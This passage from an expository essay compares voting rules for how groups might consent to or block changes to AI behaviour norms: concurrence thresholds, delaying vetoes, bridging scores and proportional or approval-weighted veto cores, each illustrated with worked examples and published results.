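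A rule that lets a group block a change only if at least 60% of its members vote no has the same effect as one that requires more than 40% to vote yes, provided everyone votes. The two rules differ when people abstain. Suppose 35 members of a group of 100 vote yes, 25 vote no and 40 don't vote. If the group needs more than 40 yes votes to consent, it refuses. If it needs 60 no votes to object, the change goes ahead. Requiring objections prevents changes from failing through apathy, but it also lets a change pass because a group never heard about it. It suits groups whose members reliably receive the proposals and have time to organise.

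Either version also needs an overall majority, since otherwise a change with 41% support in every group would pass. In the example, this requirement would rarely block a change, because average support across the nine groups falls below half only about one time in 700.

A lower threshold helps a lot when small groups refuse because of who happens to sit in them, but much less when support differs widely between groups. When each of the 945 delegates had a 60% chance of voting yes, 45 groups of 21 all consented 0.02% of the time. With a threshold of 40%, they would all consent about 20% of the time. But if support varies between groups with a standard deviation of 20 points, lowering the threshold from 50% to 40% raises the chance that nine groups all consent only from 4% to 21%. In Bosnia, two thirds of an entity's members must vote against a bill to defeat it at the final stage, but party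 discipline can still deliver those votes.

### Delaying a change instead of defeating it

A group's refusal can also delay a change rather than block it. Britain's House of Lords can hold up most bills for about a year, but the elected House of Commons can then pass them without the Lords' consent. Similarly, in a body with nine groups, a change that all nine accept could take effect at once. If any group refused, the drafters would wait until the next revision and then need only a majority of all voters.

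With support averaging 60% and a standard deviation of 10 points, 79% of changes would have to wait. If the wait is 103 days, which is the average gap between OpenAI's revisions of its Model Spec, the average delay across all changes is 81 days. Under a full veto it would be about 385 days, assuming the outcome of each new attempt is independent of earlier ones. A group that never relents can block a change permanently under a full veto, but for only 103 days under a delaying veto.

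Letting a group delay a decision rather than veto it limits what the group can gain by holding out. In the earlier example, ten people stood to lose 200 points while 90 others stood to gain 900, so a full veto let the ten demand up to 900. If the gains build up evenly over ten years and a refusal lasts one year, the 90 lose only 90 points by waiting, so they won't give up more than that to avoid the delay. This protects the 90 from an exaggerated demand, but it also means the ten can't get full compensation for a real loss of 200.

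The group still has time to persuade others or propose a better draft. That time has some value if the majority is undecided or the drafters missed something, but very little if everyone knew about the loss and voted for the change anyway. A delay is also poor protection against a permanent change, which does the same damage a few months later. When the existing norm is hurting people, even 103 days may be too long, so the organisers may want to let urgent changes take effect provisionally while the groups reconsider them.

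The next table compares these remedies for nine equal, independent groups with the same average support of 60% and standard deviation of 10 points.

| Rule | Chance of passing | Smallest share that can block | If one whole group is opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine groups, over 50% in each | 21% | 5.6% | The change fails |
| Eight of nine, over 50% in each | 57% | 11.1% | The change can pass |
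| Seven of nine, over 50% in each | 84% | 16.7% | The change can pass |
| All nine, over 40% in each | 81% | 6.7% | The change fails |
| All nine, over 50% in each, but a refusal only delays | 21% at once, nearly all after the delay | 5.6% to delay, 50% to defeat | The change can pass later |

On these assumptions, a 40% threshold raises the chance of passage nearly as much as a seven-of-nine rule and gives up far less protection. I would try it first where groups tend to reject proposals by narrow margins, and use the other two options when one group rejects almost everything by a wide margin.

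### Scores that don't fall when groups are added

Projects that rank statements by the product score have a related problem, because the score drops whenever the number of groups goes up. The size-weighted geometric mean doesn't:

G = a₁^s₁ · a₂^s₂ · … · aₖ^sₖ

Here aⱼ is the approval rate in group j and sⱼ is the group's share of the population. Splitting a group lowers the score only if the parts have different approval rates. If a group with 85% approval splits into halves with 95% and 75%, the score falls from 0.85 to 0.84.

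The weights matter because without them, splitting a group can change the ranking. In the earlier example, splitting one of two equal groups moved a statement with approval rates of 98% and 72% ahead of one with 85% in both. Taking an ordinary cube root of the new product wouldn't reverse this, because the uneven statement would still lead by 0.88 to 0.85. With weights, the statement with 85% approval in both groups leads by 0.85 to 0.84 before and after the split.

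But the weights also make a small group's opposition count for little. If a group with 5% of the population gives a statement 10% approval and everyone else gives it 90%, the product is 0.09, but the size-weighted mean is 0.81, well above the cut-off of 0.723 from Collective Constitutional AI. Organisers who want a small group to keep its veto have to check its approval separately.

Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, in *The Structure of Bridging*, place this mean in a family of scores. For two groups with shares w and 1 − w, the family is:

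M = (w · a₁^p + (1 − w) · a₂^p)^(1/p)

When p is 1, M is overall approval. As p approaches 0, M approaches the size-weighted geometric mean, and as p goes to minus infinity, it approaches the minimum score. In the earlier example, one segment has 90% of the population and 90% approval, and a small one has 50% approval. M is then 0.85 at p = 0, 0.83 at p = −1 and 0.63 at p = −10. Lowering p gives a dissenting group more weight, but p has to be well below zero before a small group makes much difference.

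Every score in the family with p below 1 has a property that the product lacks. If the total number of approvers is fixed, the score is highest when the approval rate is the same in every group. Blair and colleagues show what the product does instead with groups of 70 and 30 people and a statement that 60 of the 100 approve:

- If 42 people in the large group and 18 in the small one approve, both groups have 60% approval and the product is 0.36.
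- If 30 people in each group approve, the rates are 43% and 100% and the product is 0.43.

The second statement has the higher product, although most of the large group disapproves of it. A concurrence rule with simple majorities would pass the first statement and reject the second. The size-weighted geometric mean also ranks the first statement higher, at 0.60 compared with 0.55.

This is because the product rises with the number of pairs of approvers from different groups, which is 42 × 18 = 756 in the first case and 30 × 30 = 900 in the second. Someone who wants statements that connect as many people as possible across a divide might reasonably prefer the second. Consent, however, depends on the approval rate inside each group.

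### Many partitions instead of one

Even a better formula depends on well-chosen groups. Blair and colleagues object that Polis and Remesh both score statements against a single partition of the population, which can miss other important divisions. Two people in the same Polis cluster may disagree about most of the statements that matter to a particular proposal.

Their alternative uses every statement to make its own partition. To score statement x:

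1. Take another statement, y, and divide the participants into those who approve of y and those who disapprove.
2. Find the approval rate of x in each of the two groups.
3. Combine the two rates into a score, for example by taking the lower one.
4. Repeat this for the other statements and average the results.

In an example with six participants, four approve of x and two approve of y. One of y's two approvers and three of its four disapprovers approve of x, so the approval rates of x are 1/2 and 3/4, and the minimum is 1/2. With more statements, x gets a score for each division of the participants, and its average stays high only if x is popular on both sides of most divisions.

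Blair and colleagues prove that averaging of this kind is the only method that meets three conditions. Participants' names must not matter, duplicating every participant must leave the score unchanged, and the score from two sets of statements together must be the average of their separate scores, weighted by the number of statements in each. The last condition is largely what forces the method to be an average, but it also means that if participants submit twenty statements about one dispute and one about another, the first dispute counts twenty times as much. Moderators can remove off-topic statements, and Blair and colleagues suggest giving more weight to substantial ones, but somebody then has to judge which statements are substantial.

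They also propose a score called pairwise disagreement, which keeps the product but adjusts it for group size. For each division, the score is 4w(1 − w) · a₁a₂. Its average over divisions is proportional to the total disagreement between all pairs of people who approve of statement x, where two people's disagreement is the share of statements on which they voted differently. A statement scores well if many people approve of it and they agree on little else.

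Blair and colleagues compared the methods using approval ballots from experiments at the French presidential elections of 2002 (2,597 voters, 16 candidates) and 2007 (2,836 voters, 12 candidates). In their main tests, the p-mean was the minimum score, averaged over these many divisions. For 2007, this average and pairwise disagreement both ranked the centrist François Bayrou first. He had the highest approval, 47%, and his supporters were spread across the political spectrum. The Polis method ranked him 11th out of 12 because of where its clustering happened to divide the voters.

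The 2002 results were less clear-cut. The p-mean and Polis both chose Jean-Pierre Chevènement, who had 30% approval, while pairwise disagreement chose Lionel Jospin, who had 40% approval but from a less varied group of supporters. Neither choice is obviously wrong.

Blair and colleagues then hid some of the votes and checked how closely each method's ranking matched the one it produced from the complete data. They repeated this 20 times at each level of missing votes. Both new methods stayed fairly stable. The Polis ranking deteriorated once more than half the votes were missing. When votes were hidden in a way that imitates how Polis chooses which statements to show, and few votes remained, its rankings were negatively correlated with the complete ones. In the public Polis datasets they examined, the typical conversation has only 15.5% of the possible votes. The size-weighted geometric mean,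 tested only in an appendix, was about as stable as the minimum.

A statement's score can also depend heavily on how participants are grouped, even when the votes stay the same. Blair and colleagues recalculated the scores of 371 statements from a real Polis conversation. When they used Polis's own groups, their results matched the official scores exactly. When they regrouped the participants with a method meant to be as close to Polis's as possible, one statement's score changed by 0.565.

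They also applied the methods to a Polis conversation about Seattle's $15 minimum wage, with 339 participants and 54 statements. The p-mean ranked highest a statement that businesses shouldn't pay less than a livable wage, which 63% approved. Polis's top statement warned that customers would have to pay more and might spend less. It had 59% approval, from a less varied group. Pairwise disagreement chose a statement that the policy was a good if imperfect start on income inequality, which 72% approved. Without a complete set of votes to check against, these results illustrate the methods but don't show which is most accurate.

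The case for stability depends on such experiments. At Seattle's rate of voting, the mathematical guarantee for pairwise disagreement would require more than a billion participants to estimate a score within 0.1 with 95% confidence. Blair and colleagues acknowledge that their worst-case bounds may be unattainable on real platforms.

Averaging has a more basic limitation for a body that has promised vetoes, because it can't guarantee that any particular group's refusal will block a statement. Suppose a statement has 80% approval on both sides of nine divisions, but only 10% on one side of the tenth. The average of the ten minimum scores is still 0.73. The method can still find promising drafts without depending on one clustering.

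### Blocking power without fixed groups

In 1981, the economist Hervé Moulin proposed a guarantee that doesn't require organisers to draw groups. Any set of people can act as a coalition, and the larger it is, the more options it can rule out.

*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to choosing a statement that represents common ground. A coalition with a share t of the voters can block an option if its members all prefer the same other options to it, and those make up more than a share 1 − t of all options. For example, 30% of the voters can block a statement if they agree that more than 70% of the alternatives are better. The options that no coalition can block form the proportional veto core.

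Suppose three people have to choose among four drafts, A, B, C and D. Two of them rank the drafts in that order and the third ranks them in reverse. A majority vote would choose A. But the third person is a third of the electorate and prefers three quarters of the drafts to A, which is more than the two thirds she needs, so she can block it. The other two can together block C and D, which leaves only B.

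One way to find such an option is to have people veto drafts in turn. Start with one more draft than there are voters, and let each voter in turn strike out the remaining draft she likes least. The last draft is always in the core:

1. Suppose a coalition of t people could block the last draft because they all prefer some set of drafts to it.
2. Each of them struck out a draft she liked less than the last one, since the last one was still available. Those t drafts can't be in the preferred set.
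3. With n voters and n + 1 drafts, that leaves at most n − t drafts in the set, or a share of (n − t)/(n + 1).
4. To block, the share would have to be above (n − t)/n, so the coalition falls short.

When the population is large and an AI model can generate endless statements, Chooi and colleagues sample both people and statements and accept a small error. The sample size doesn't depend on the size of the population, but their formula requires about 10,800 statements to keep the error within 0.1 with 95% confidence. Asking people to find the worst of thousands of statements is realistic only if software predicts most of the answers.

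When people can also call an option unacceptable, the core may contain only options that everyone rejects. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that reduces to three people and four drafts. Each person ranks a different one of the first three drafts last and finds the other two acceptable. They all find the fourth draft unacceptable, but none of them ranks it last. Each person can block her own last choice, so only the fourth draft remains in the core.

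Their remedy, the Approval-Weighted Veto Core, asks people which options they find acceptable as well as how they rank them. A coalition blocks an option if none of its members approve of the option and:

coalition size / number of people who approve of the option > 1 − share of options that all its members prefer to it

An option that nobody approves of fails automatically. In the example, all four drafts therefore fail and the existing norm stays in place. That may be too strict when two of the three people accept each of the other drafts. Dong and colleagues point out that a proportional rule gives every individual the power to block something when there are more options than people, and that a body may reasonably want less protection.

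If 20 of 100 people find one of ten drafts unacceptable and the other 80 approve of it, the left side is 20/80, or 0.25. The 20 can block the draft if they all prefer more than 75% of the drafts to it, which means at least eight. With 51 opponents and 49 supporters, the left side is above 1, so the opponents can block the draft however they rank it, and in general no option can pass if a majority finds it unacceptable.

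Giving everyone twice as much blocking power under the proportional rule would also let any majority block, but it would double the power of small minorities too. The approval-weighted rule increases their power much less:

| Coalition's share of the voters | Options it can rule out, proportional rule | Approval-weighted rule | Doubled proportional rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 11% | 20% |
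| 20% | 20% | 25% | 40% |
| 30% | 30% | 43% | 60% |
| 40% | 40% | 67% | 80% |

The approval-weighted figures are the coalition's share divided by everyone else's, and they are guaranteed even if everyone else approves of every option. The rule also avoids an odd result of the doubled version, in which adding a voter who finds an option unacceptable can cause that option to pass, because the coalition that had blocked it is now a smaller share of the electorate.

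Dong and colleagues tested the rules on five datasets. CoVal contains people's rankings of four AI-generated answers to ethical questions, along with any answers they flagged as unacceptable. The political data come from surveys at real elections. The kidney and Moral Machine data combine randomly generated options with people's measured moral preferences about who should receive a transplant and how a self-driving car should behave. The fifth dataset is entirely simulated. The table counts the elections in which each rule accepted at least one option it arguably shouldn't have. In the version of the proportional rule used here, only people who disapprove of an option can help block it.

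| Dataset | Elections | Majority approval: accepts an option a minority could block under the proportional rule | Proportional rule: accepts an option most people don't approve of | Approval-weighted rule: either problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoVal | 319 | 50 | 52 | 0 |
| Simulated | 600 | 115 | 347 | 0 |
| Political | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Kidney | 60 | 37 | 60 | 0 |
| Moral Machine | 60 | 0 | 60 | 0 |

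The zeros in the last column follow from the rule's definition, so the useful result is how often the other two rules fail. In CoVal, the most relevant dataset for AI norms, majority approval accepted an option despite a blocking minority in about one election in six. The approval-weighted rule gave extra protection while accepting roughly as many options as majority approval did.

Both cores require people to rank or score several options, which a yes-no vote doesn't let them do. The approval-weighted core also requires people to say which options they find acceptable. With only two options, the new text and the old one, the proportional core keeps the majority's choice. The approval-weighted core lets people block the new text if more than a third of all voters reject it and everyone else approves, so it works like a two-thirds supermajority, and a 10% minority has no power under either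 core.

A 10% minority can rule out even its least favourite option only if there are at least eleven drafts under the proportional rule, or ten under the approval-weighted one. The number of drafts therefore affects how small a minority can block something, much as the number of groups does under a concurrence rule, where the same minority needs five equal groups. The advantage over a concurrence rule is that the minority's members don't have to be in the same group, because their rankings identify them as a coalition. The disadvantage is that they can block only their worst options, while a group with a veto can refuse every change.

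People may also have reason to misreport their views, since someone who calls an acceptable draft unacceptable gains the right to help block it. Dong and colleagues leave the question of honest voting to future work.

Whoever writes the drafts can also weaken a coalition. Suppose 35% of voters rank one of ten drafts last, and everyone else approves of it. Under either rule, the 35% can block it. Under the proportional rule, they can do so only if they prefer more than 65% of the drafts to it. If the drafters add five absurd drafts that everyone ranks even lower, the coalition prefers only nine of the fifteen drafts, or 60%, and loses its veto. Under the approval-weighted rule, ten such drafts are enough to remove the veto. Organisers who use these rules therefore need to control who can add drafts as carefully as who draws the groups.
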